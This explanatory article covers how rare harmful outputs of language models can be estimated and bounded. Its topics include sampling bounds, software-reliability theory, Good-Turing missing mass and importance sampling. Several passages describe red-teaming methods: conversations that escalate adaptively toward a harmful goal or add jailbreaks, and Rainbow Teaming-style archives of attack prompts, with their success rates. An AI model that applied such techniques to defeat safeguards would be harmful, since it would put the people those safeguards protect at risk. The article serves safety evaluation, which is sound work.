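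The right-hand column is very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would have a 63% chance of at least one flag per request. The judge seems to do better than that on Olmo-3-7B. Even if every flag on that model's replies were a false alarm, and these were spread evenly over the requests, the false alarm rate would be about one in 50,000. The judge may do worse on models whose replies are more often borderline, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

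These figures are shares of requests, not harm rates, because a request counts the same whether it produced one harmful reply or 9,000, and ordinary users rarely send such requests. If all 10,000 replies to a request were harmless, that shows only that the prompt risk is below about 0.03%, and only for that exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could shift its risk by several orders of magnitude.

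Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, describe a prompt by the number of replies it takes to get an unsafe one. If each reply has probability r of being unsafe, that number averages 1/r. They note that it may be more replies than anyone can feasibly sample, so researchers turn to methods such as importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where harm is more common.

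### Certifying a distribution of conversations

Sampling single requests also misses conversations in which a user approaches a harmful goal gradually. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, sampled whole conversations and used Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the probability that at least one reply would reveal the dangerous information sought.

Their main tests covered 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical or biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, they generated 100 questions related to the harmful goal but less openly harmful, and linked questions with similar meanings to form a network. They defined several ways of sampling a conversation from this network. One picks questions at random and sometimes adds a jailbreak, a passage meant to defeat the model's safeguards. Another follows links between related questions. An adaptive method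 tends to move towards the harmful goal when the model answers and to back away when it refuses.

For each scenario and method, the researchers drew 50 conversations and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The table shows some of the 95% intervals for cybercrime, taking the median of each end over the scenarios:

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
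| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Whatever the exact figure for DeepSeek-R1, a risk above 70% is far too high. Nova Premier's interval, which is what 50 clean conversations produce, includes harm rates as high as one in 14 conversations. Lowering the interval's upper end to one in a million would take about 3.7 million clean conversations.

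The intervals also apply only to conversations generated by the researchers' methods. Changing the method moved the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 from 3–21% to 20–47% for the same model and scenarios. As Wang and colleagues argue, their approach is better than a fixed list of attacks because it covers a vast number of possible conversations, but a developer would still need to know how closely those conversations resemble the ones real attackers will have. *Lumos* (2025) at least makes the assumed distribution of prompts explicit, using a programming language in which a tester specifies that distribution, the number of samples and the confidence level. Its examples include a specification from Wang and colleagues' work.

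### What software engineers learned about extreme reliability

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They treated each input as an independent chance of failure, which gives the same formula as aggregate risk. A system that only just met the requirement would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a first failure to 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system met the requirement would take about three times as long, with no failures in that time.

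Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use but each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. The exception does not apply to flight control software, which receives about ten inputs a second.

Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a developer can run many copies in parallel without waiting for real conversations. A large company could generate three million replies. Checking them may take longer than generating them, a problem that Butler and Finelli also raised. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, people would have to review about 3,000 flagged replies, or 110 million for the 110 billion samples in the earlier example.

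Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. If the observer starts out knowing essentially nothing and the system has run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failure is

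t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has a 50% chance of working for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a language model that has produced no harmful outputs in 10,000 samples has about a 1% chance of producing none in its next million uses.

### Using evidence from before the test

A developer rarely starts out knowing nothing, and prior evidence can reduce the testing needed. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, the prior belief counts as b hours of failure-free operation, so the formula becomes

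(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t)

In samples rather than hours, if a developer's existing knowledge is equivalent to 2.9 million clean samples, the developer needs only another 100,000 clean samples to reach 3 million.

The choice of b is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a team that wants to claim a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand hours. The team would have to believe nearly all of the claim before the test began.

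A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about the next one. If a development process has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior view of its success rate, its chance of succeeding next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A company whose last four models all met the target would have a five in six chance of meeting it with the next. This estimate also assumes that the new model is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software. They concluded that combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

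Another option is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of one in 10,000, so this approach is realistic for an AI developer who also has filters and human review. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards do not all fail on the same prompts. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that failures are independent, citing an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict.

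Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, say that the lowest failure rate anyone can establish depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They add that they never proposed a fixed number, though readers sometimes credit them with proving that nobody can establish a rate below one in 10,000 or 100,000. By 2011, cheaper computing had made much larger tests possible, but it had also made other doubts more important, such as whether the test system and the judge of correctness could be trusted.

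### Why a change to the model restarts the count

Clean samples are evidence only about the system that produced them, so retraining the model, editing the system prompt or changing the temperature resets the count to zero. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a prompt produced no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.

Repairs have the same effect, even when they are meant to make the system safer. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make software, and that running the new version for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one command and control system they examined, raising the average time between failures by a factor of 3.7 took nearly 12 times as much total testing.

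A developer who trains a model on the prompts it failed and then repeats those prompts will probably see no failures, but this shows little about other prompts. The new test therefore needs new prompts. The old results may still count as prior evidence if the change to the model was small, though nobody has a reliable rule for how much to discount them.

Frequent updates also limit what a record of real use can show. If a product has a million uses a day and changes every week, each version gets at most 7 million uses. Even if none of them produced a harmful output, the record could establish only that the version's harm rate was below about one in 2.3 million, and by then the next version would have replaced it.

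## What does it mean to say that a test covered a model's outputs?

Developers use the word "coverage" to describe how many kinds of output a test reached, which a low upper limit on the harm rate doesn't show. The word has at least three meanings. Coverage can be the share of a map's cells that contain an output, the share of the model's output types that appeared in the test, or the probability that a new output from the model belongs to one of those types.

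Suppose a model's replies fall into 1,000 types. A hundred common types share 99.9% of the probability equally, and the other 900 share the remaining 0.1%. A test of 10,000 replies will almost certainly include every common type and about ten of the rare ones. If these 110 types fall in 60 cells of a 400-cell map, the same test has three very different coverage figures:

| Meaning of coverage | Calculation | Result |
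|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 60 / 400 | 15% |
| Types seen | 110 / 1,000 | 11% |
| Probability seen | 99.9% for the common types, plus a tiny amount | 99.9% |

A developer could truthfully report any of these figures. Only the last indicates how often users will receive an output the test never reached, which is about 1,000 times a day at a million daily uses. The share of types shows that nobody has looked at 890 kinds of reply. The share of cells depends partly on how the researchers drew the grid, and some cells may be impossible to fill.

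Safety tests often measure coverage by counting categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports a coverage score, which is the number of threat categories, out of six, in which its attacks succeeded. One successful attack is enough to count a category, so a model that fails once in a million attempts in each category can get the same score as one that fails every time.

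### Estimating the probability of what the test missed

Missing mass is the total probability of all types of output that a sample did not contain. For a sample of n outputs, it is

Mₙ = Σ P(k), summed over every type k that is not in the sample

Estimating the probability of things nobody has seen sounds impossible, but Alan Turing found a way while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War. I. J. Good published it in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple argument for the formula, but Good later forgot the details. If f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once in the sample, the Good–Turing estimate is

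estimated missing mass = f₁ / n

*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) gives one way to understand the estimate. An output would surprise someone who had seen only the others if its type doesn't occur among them, which happens exactly when the type appears once in the full sample. In a sample of n outputs, f₁ are surprises in this sense, and the fraction f₁/n is a good guide to how often the next output will be a surprise. In the model with 1,000 types, about ten rare types appear once each, so the estimate is about 10/10,000, or 0.1%, which is correct.

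Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 outputs into types and finds 40 types that appear only once. The estimated missing mass is 0.4%. At a million uses a day, about 4,000 outputs a day would belong to types that did not appear in the test.

The missing mass depends on how finely the developer divides the outputs into types. If "advice about painkillers" is one type, it may appear dozens of times. Splitting it by drug, age group and symptom could leave many types with a single output. The same 10,000 outputs might then have 400 types that appear once, and the missing mass would be 4%, or 40,000 outputs a day. If every different wording counted as a type, nearly every long reply would be unique and the missing mass would be close to 100%. The model is the same throughout, so the missing mass means little unless the developer also explains what counts as a type.

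The estimate also has a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is off by no more than

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

For 10,000 outputs and 95% confidence, this is about five percentage points, which is far larger than the 0.4% estimate. The guarantee must hold even for the worst possible distribution, and the usual error is much smaller. Chance would typically change the count of 40 by about six from one test to the next, which moves the estimate by 0.06 percentage points.

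A more serious danger is that the sampled outputs are not independent. If a developer sends 100 prompts 100 times each, most types of reply will appear many times and hardly any will appear only once. The estimated missing mass will be near zero, even if the 100 prompts left out most of what users ask about.

### Why missing mass does not measure harm

The 4,000 unseen outputs a day could all be harmless, such as poems about unusual animals, or they could include hundreds of dangerous instructions. The Good–Turing formula uses only the number of times each type appeared, so it gives the same estimate in both cases.

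At best, missing mass is an upper limit on the harm rate, and rarely a useful one. Suppose a perfect judge has found no harm in the 10,000 outputs, and harmful and harmless outputs never share a type. Any harmful output must then belong to an unseen type, so the harm rate cannot exceed the missing mass. But the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.4%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the harm rate from the same test. The Good–Turing estimate is the lower of the two only if fewer than three types appear exactly once.

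Even this upper limit does not hold if a type mixes harmful and harmless outputs. A correct dose and a tenfold overdose could both count as "advice about painkillers", so a type that appeared many times in the test can still include harmful outputs that did not appear. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same problem in programs, where one input of a given type may expose an error and another may not. Including the judge's verdict in the definition of a type solves this, but only for the kinds of harm the judge can detect.

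Missing mass is more useful as a guide to whether to keep sampling and as a warning about the judge. If 0.4% of outputs belong to types not seen in the sample, nobody has checked the judge's accuracy on those types.

It also matters how the missing probability is spread. The same missing mass could consist of a few types that hundreds of people receive every day, or of thousands of types that hardly anyone receives. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, therefore estimate an upper limit on the probability of the most common unseen type. If there are K possible types in total, a simple version of the limit is

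ln(K/α) / n

where α is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 possible types, 10,000 outputs and 95% confidence, the limit is about 0.1%. The developer can then be fairly confident that no single unseen type will reach more than about 1,000 users a day. This is the rule of three with an allowance for watching many types at once. If nobody knows how many types there are, Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit can depend on the sample size alone, and they derive one that also uses the observed counts.

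Their approach is also less sensitive to sorting mistakes. In genetic sequencing, copying errors create many apparent species that don't exist. A program that sorts replies by meaning could similarly put an ordinary reply with odd wording into its own type by mistake. Forty such mistakes would double the missing mass in the earlier example. In tests with artificial errors of this kind, rules for when to stop sampling remained reliable if they were based on the most common unseen type, while rules based on coverage could stop too early or require far more samples.

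### Counting species of program behaviour

Software testers have used these estimates for longer than AI developers. One of their tools is the fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Böhme (2018) argues in *STADS* that testing can show that bugs are absent with a certain likelihood, whereas the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said it could show only their presence. The estimation method comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species they have caught only once or twice to estimate how many they haven't caught.

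Böhme ran a popular fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library used in many browsers. A "species" was a path through the program's code, together with whether the input caused a crash. Two of the progress reports show how differently types and probability can behave:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
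| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 8 in 10 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |

After 12 hours, the fuzzer seemed to have missed more than a fifth of the paths, yet all of those paths together had a probability of only seven in a million. The probability comes from the Good–Turing formula, 447 divided by 63.6 million. The share of paths requires an estimate of the total number, for which Böhme used a formula called Chao1. For a large sample, it is approximately

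total types ≈ types seen + f₁² / (2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. AFL had found 4,944 paths, so the estimated total was 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370.

That total was probably too high. By the end of the week, after 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the fuzzer had found about 91% of the paths after 12 hours, rather than 78%. Estimating how many types exist is harder than estimating their combined probability, because a vast number of extremely rare types could exist and hardly appear in the sample.

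These estimates are hard to check independently because nobody knows the true total for a large program. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to test 12 estimators on artificial programs with known totals. On real programs, they plan to check whether the estimates change when they divide the test into different time intervals. The choice of intervals is arbitrary, so it shouldn't affect a reliable estimate.

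Fuzzers such as AFL also break the assumption of independent samples, because they build new inputs from earlier successful ones. The chance of finding a particular error therefore rises during the test. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk in such cases. An engineer who trusted them might need to run the test orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. The same warning applies to an automated attacker that improves its prompts based on which ones worked.

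With independent samples, the error can go the other way. One input may run through hundreds of new pieces of code at once, and the Good–Turing formula counts each piece. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, explain the consequence with a chain of inequalities:

chance of a new bug ≤ chance of anything new ≤ expected number of new things

The formula estimates the last quantity, which can be far larger than the others. In Lee and Böhme's example, a program's 100th run enters a long, rarely used section of code, and the number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method reduced the median error to a fifth of its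 previous size.

A developer who sorts the individual claims in a model's replies would face the same problem, because one long reply on an obscure subject could contain twenty new claims. Counting replies instead of claims would avoid the problem.

### Unseen answers from language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, mainly to study what models know and when they are wrong. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues estimated how many mathematical theorems a model could name. They asked for 20 theorems in each of 30,000 queries, checked the names against reference websites and counted how often each theorem appeared. They then predicted how many new theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers, using a smoothed version of the Good–Turing method that also takes into account theorems seen several times.

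The predictions changed some rankings. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but their estimated totals were 1,064 and 1,189. Across nine models and several ways of counting theorems and diseases, the share of the estimated total that had already appeared ranged from 19% to 100%. These are shares of types, so they don't show how often a user would see the missing ones. The predictions also extrapolate very far beyond the sample, and Böhme mentions that ecologists normally advise going no further than twice the original sample size.

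Other work uses much smaller samples. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) took ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They then estimated the number of possible meanings and used it as a sign of uncertainty. This estimate identified wrong answers as well as or better than many leading alternatives.

Part of McCabe and colleagues' method assumes that the share of probability a sample has covered equals the share of possible meanings it has covered. Suppose seven of ten sampled answers share one meaning and the other three each have their own. The Good–Turing formula estimates that the sample has covered 70% of the probability. The method takes this as the share of meanings seen, so four meanings imply a total of 4/0.7, or about 5.7. The two shares are equal only in special cases, such as when every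 meaning is equally likely. Otherwise, the missing 30% of the probability could belong to one meaning or to thousands. Treating the two shares as equal may be acceptable in a rough score for spotting wrong answers, but it would be a serious mistake in a safety test.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) uses missing mass to decide how many times to ask a question. The method keeps sampling while each new answer substantially reduces the missing mass. If the right answer may still be among the unseen ones, it adds an "everything else" option to its list of possible answers. A safety report could similarly list unseen types of output as a separate category with an estimated probability.

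### Searching for something to put in every cell

Random sampling fills the common cells of a map over and over and may never reach the rare ones. Quality-diversity search aims to find a good example for as many cells as possible. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

1. Choose the metrics, divide the map into cells and decide how to score an output's quality.
2. Generate some random outputs and place each one in its cell. If several fall in the same cell, keep only the best.
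3. Pick one of the stored outputs at random and change it slightly.
4. Measure the changed output. If its cell is empty, or if it beats the output already there, store it. Otherwise, throw it away.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times.

The result is an archive of the best output found for each cell. Storing mediocre outputs from unusual cells helps the search, because a small change to one of them may lead to a cell that no common output could reach directly.

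Bazzaz and Cooper generated *Super Mario Bros.* levels by choosing a cell first, rather than changing levels and seeing where they landed. They picked a cell with few levels and used a constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution satisfying a set of rules, to build a level for it. The axes were density (the number of tiles that aren't background) and difficulty (the number of enemies and hazards). They stopped adding to a cell once it held ten levels.

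The search ran for 12 hours under each of three sets of rules about how tiles may fit together. With the loosest rules, 313 of 315 attempts succeeded, compared with 177 of 200 with the strictest, and successful attempts took one second on average instead of 150. The systematic search filled many cells that random generation with the same rules left empty.

The finished map shows which combinations of density and difficulty the rules allow, but not how common they are. Two cells could each hold ten levels even if the generator would fill one in a third of random runs and the other in one run in a billion. A MAP-Elites archive, which keeps one output per cell, has the same limitation. Recording how often the search visited each cell wouldn't help, because the search deliberately changes what it generates.

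### Archives of attack prompts

Rainbow Teaming, introduced in 2024, applied quality-diversity search to language models. Each cell of its archive stands for a combination of a risk category, such as fraud, and an attack style, such as role play. One language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit another cell, the target model replies, and a judge decides whether the new prompt works better than the one already in that cell. A cell with a successful attack reveals a weakness in the target.

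The method's success varies widely between target models. *RainbowPlus* (2025), which introduces a successor to it, ran the original for 1,000 rounds on each of six test datasets. The original's attack success rates were 3–14% against Gemma-2-9B, 29–32% against Qwen2.5-7B, 36–47% against Llama-3.1-8B and 54–64% against Ministral-8B.

Another successor, described in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), also sorts attacks by risk category and style. It filled significantly more of the grid than every method it was compared with, on every target model. It also had the best QD-score, which is the summed quality of all stored prompts and so increases with both the number of filled cells and the strength of the attacks.

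A broad archive is useful because an attacker program optimized only for success may end up repeating a few tricks. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) therefore recommends tracking the spread of attacks as well as their success rate. But neither measure shows how often a model produces harm. Suppose two models each have successful attacks in 60 of 100 cells. The stored prompts for the first are ordinary questions that produce harm nine times in ten, while those for the second are elaborate tricks that worked once in a thousand tries. The archives have the same coverage, but the first model is far more dangerous to the public.

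Repeating each stored prompt would reveal its prompt risk, but not how often people send similar prompts.

### Estimating what a model can reach

A search that leaves a cell empty gives no guarantee about that cell, because a better search might have filled it. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) offers a method with a guarantee, borrowed from control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft. It defines a model's reachable set as every measured result that at least one input can produce from a given starting point. To estimate this set, a tester divides the possible results into N bins, draws inputs at random and records which bins the outputs fall in.

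The guarantee follows from a short calculation. If a bin has probability p, then m independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of up to N such bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this equal to an accepted error δ and solving for m gives

m = ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

With at least this many samples (and at least N), the tester can be confident, at level 1 − δ, that they have seen every bin with probability p or more.

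For complicated results, Cheng and colleagues suggest using only two bins, such as "safe" and "unsafe". With 95% confidence and p set to one in a million, this requires about 3.7 million samples. The rule of three requires only 3 million for the same rate because it covers one bin instead of two. The method therefore doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to find rare outputs.

The guarantee also means less than the word "reachable" suggests. Like an empty cell on a level generator's map, a bin may be empty only because its results are rare or need inputs the tester never drew. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a different choice of inputs, starting points or measurements. The measurement must also be a fixed rule with a limited range, so a harm judge that gave different verdicts on the same output would not qualify.

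Their experiments show that a bin can look unreachable with one kind of prompt but be reachable with another. They asked three small language models for stories at different levels of formality and gave feedback over five turns. Without examples in the request, no model could reach every level from at least 90% of the conversation openings. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

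### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Testers pursue coverage because they hope it will lead them to faults. One reason to expect this is that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, as Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage*.

But a test can run a faulty line of code without triggering the fault. A line that divides one number by another may run correctly a million times and fail only when the second number is zero. In the libjpeg-turbo test, the estimated share of paths found rose from 78% after 12 hours to 99.7% after a week, and the fuzzer never found a crash. This shows that a test can find hundreds of new behaviours without finding a fault, but it is weak evidence against coverage in general, because it comes from one program that may have had no crashes to find.

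Lee and Böhme give broader evidence that new behaviour is a poor measure of bugs. They checked estimates of the chance of finding a bug against known bugs, and the standard Good–Turing method had 10 to 100 times as much error as their own. Part of the reason is that Good–Turing counts every new piece of code, though few of those pieces contain bugs.

The comparison with language models is imperfect, because most of a language model's code runs for every reply, whether it is a recipe or instructions for a weapon. A single harmless prompt could cover almost all of that code. Developers therefore have to define their own types of prompt and output, and higher coverage will help them find harm only if those types separate situations where the model behaves differently. For advice about medicines, testing a hundred types based on the drug and the patient's age would probably reveal more dosing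 errors than testing a thousand based on tone and length.

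## How can harm that one prompt rarely produces be estimated?

Even when a developer knows which prompt is of concern, repeating it may not be a practical way to measure its risk. Suppose the prompt risk is 0.0001, meaning that one reply in 10,000 is harmful on average. A test of 500 replies has a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies. Estimating the risk with a typical error of 4.5% of the true value would take about five million replies.

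Several methods can estimate rare harm from fewer replies. Most of them rely on the exact probability of every token the model might write next, which the model's developer has but an ordinary user does not.

### Sampling from a second model

Importance sampling draws replies from a second model that produces harm more often, then corrects for the difference. Let s(y|x) be the probability that the second model gives reply y to prompt x, and let p(y|x) be the same probability for the target model (the one under test). As before, the target's prompt risk is

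r(x) = Σᵧ p(y|x) h(x, y)

where h is the harm judge's verdict. Multiplying and dividing each term by s(y|x) changes nothing:

r(x) = Σᵧ s(y|x) × [p(y|x) / s(y|x)] × h(x, y)

But the second line is an average over the second model's replies. Each harmless reply counts as zero, and each harmful reply counts as its weight, w = p(y|x) / s(y|x). A developer can therefore draw n replies, y₁ to yₙ, from the second model and calculate

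estimated r(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ h(x, yᵢ)

The weights correct for the second model writing harmful replies more often than the target does. If the second model is 5,000 times as likely as the target to write a certain harmful reply, each appearance of that reply counts as 1/5,000.

Suppose the second model produces the same harmful replies as the target, in the same proportions, but does so half the time. Every harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Out of 500 draws, about 250 will be harmful, and the estimate will be 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the target's true rate. The count typically varies by chance by about 11, so the typical error is about 4.5%. Sampling the target directly would take about five million replies to reach the same precision.

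Real weights are never this equal, because small differences between the models multiply from token to token. If the target gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 2% higher than the second model does, it is about 52 times as likely to write the whole reply. When weights vary this much, a few replies with large weights can dominate the estimate, and its error grows.

### When the second model misses a kind of harm

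The method can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose the target's harmful replies are of two kinds. The second model produces the first kind half the time but almost never produces the second:

| | Probability in target | Probability in second model | Weight | Expected number in 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of harm | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 250 |
| Second kind of harm | 0.00009 | 0.00001 | 9 | 0.005 |

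In about 199 runs out of 200, the 500 draws include no harm of the second kind, and the estimate is about 0.00001, a tenth of the true risk. In the remaining run, a single reply of the second kind adds 9/500, or 0.018, which makes the estimate about 180 times too high. The estimator is unbiased because its average over all runs equals the true risk. But a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is far too low.

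Repeating the calculation would probably not reveal the problem, because nearly every run gives the same wrong answer, with an apparent error of about 4.5%. Checking whether a few heavily weighted replies dominate the estimate would probably not reveal it either, because a usual run contains none of the missing kind of harm and its 250 harmful replies all have the same weight.

The judge's mistakes also affect this estimate. In the first example, the target model's replies are harmless 99.99% of the time and the second model's only half the time, so a harmless reply has an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply among the 500 draws, it adds about 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true risk. Importance sampling makes harmful replies easier to find but doesn't prevent false alarms. It does make false alarms easier to correct, because people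 can check a few hundred flagged replies, starting with those that have the largest weights.

### How well it works on language models

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five open models and 313 harmful requests as in their repeated-sampling test. For the second model, they altered a copy of the target to make harmful replies more likely. Stronger alteration produced harmful replies more often, but the replies were less like the target's own, which made the weights more uneven. To limit this, the researchers could blend the two models' token probabilities or let the target finish a reply that the altered model had begun. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the combination of settings that they expected to give the steadiest estimates.

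Angell and colleagues then drew 1,000 replies per request and compared the results with estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies. Most of the estimates agreed closely. The researchers report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate risks of around 0.0001.

This comparison covers only part of the range that matters, because the researchers left out every request whose 10,000 ordinary replies contained no harm. For one model, Olmo-3-7B, this excluded 82% of the requests, the ones with the rarest harm. The remaining reference values are also unreliable near the bottom of the range. A request with a true risk of 0.0001 has a 37% chance of producing no harm in 10,000 replies and being left out. When such requests stay in, their reference values average about 0.00016, which is too high.

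Some of the published estimates are much lower than any such test could confirm. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated risk was five in a trillion. This could be accurate, or it could be too low because the altered model missed the kind of harmful output the target produces most often, as in the example with two kinds of harm.

High estimates are easier to check, and sampling supported them. The researchers had another language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it a better attack. For the Phi-4 request, the highest estimate for any rewording was 0.0015, about 300 million times the original estimate. For each of 100 requests, they then drew 100 ordinary replies to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 5% with the original wording to 31% with the rewording for Phi-4, from 11%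 to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Even if the exact figures are doubtful, the estimates work well for choosing which wordings to test further.

The method also worked for failures that don't begin with a harmful request. Angell and colleagues tested two models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), with 20 leading but innocent questions for each. One question asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. They counted a reply only if a larger language model scored it at least 50 out of 100 for both the fault and coherence. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer fault.

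Outsiders cannot use this version of the method on a closed model, because making the altered copy requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The experiments covered only single replies from models that answer without writing out their reasoning first. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and longer conversations but did not test them. In both cases, each output's weight is a product over many more tokens. If the 2% difference in the earlier example continued for 2,000 tokens, the ratio would grow from 52 to more than 10^17. A conversation also needs a simulated user, which adds error if it is unrealistic.

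### Earlier work on single tokens

Research on this problem began with a much simpler task. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed small models random text, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or jumbled Spanish words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. The model always took its top choice, so only the input was random. The models had just one, two or four layers, so the researchers could run each on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

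Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that led to the chosen token. Two others, which Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, needed no example of the rare event. The better of these split the model's internal state just before its output into two parts, then combined each run's first part with every other run's second part. This turned 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which led to the rare token. The calculation assumes the two parts vary independently, which is only roughly true.

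Importance sampling gave the better estimates, but Wu and Hilton remained interested in the alternative because importance sampling can fail when examples are hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into an apparently random string. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is infeasible, yet the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

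They also acknowledge that a single forbidden token is an unrealistic danger, since a developer could simply block it.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later repeated Wu and Hilton's comparison and ranked the methods differently. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, partly because their score was undefined for an estimate of zero. The adjustment used the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. In the later study, which left out the adjustment, the importance sampling estimates were often zero for the rarest tokens because the search had found no example. Of the earlier methods, the one that recombined internal states performed best.

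The same paper introduces a method based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. Suppose a score measures how close the model is to producing the rare token. The method starts with 1,000 internal states, keeps the highest-scoring tenth, and makes slightly changed copies of them until there are 1,000 again. It then repeats the process. If the sixth round reaches the rare token, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the method has used several thousand states instead of several million. The estimate depends on a formula that describes which internal states are typical, and the paper attributes some severe underestimates to the formula's poor fit for extreme states.

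Which method came out best depended on the cost of each kind of error. The score that Wu and Hilton used, called the Itakura–Saito loss, is

loss = r/e − ln(r/e) − 1

where r is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Under this score, the recombination method beat multilevel splitting because it tended to overestimate. Under scores that treated both errors about equally, multilevel splitting was better for two of the three models and roughly tied on the third.

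When importance sampling fails, it typically underestimates the probability of harm. For a release decision, this is usually the worse error, because an estimate that is too low may expose millions of people to a dangerous model, while one that is too high may delay a safe one.

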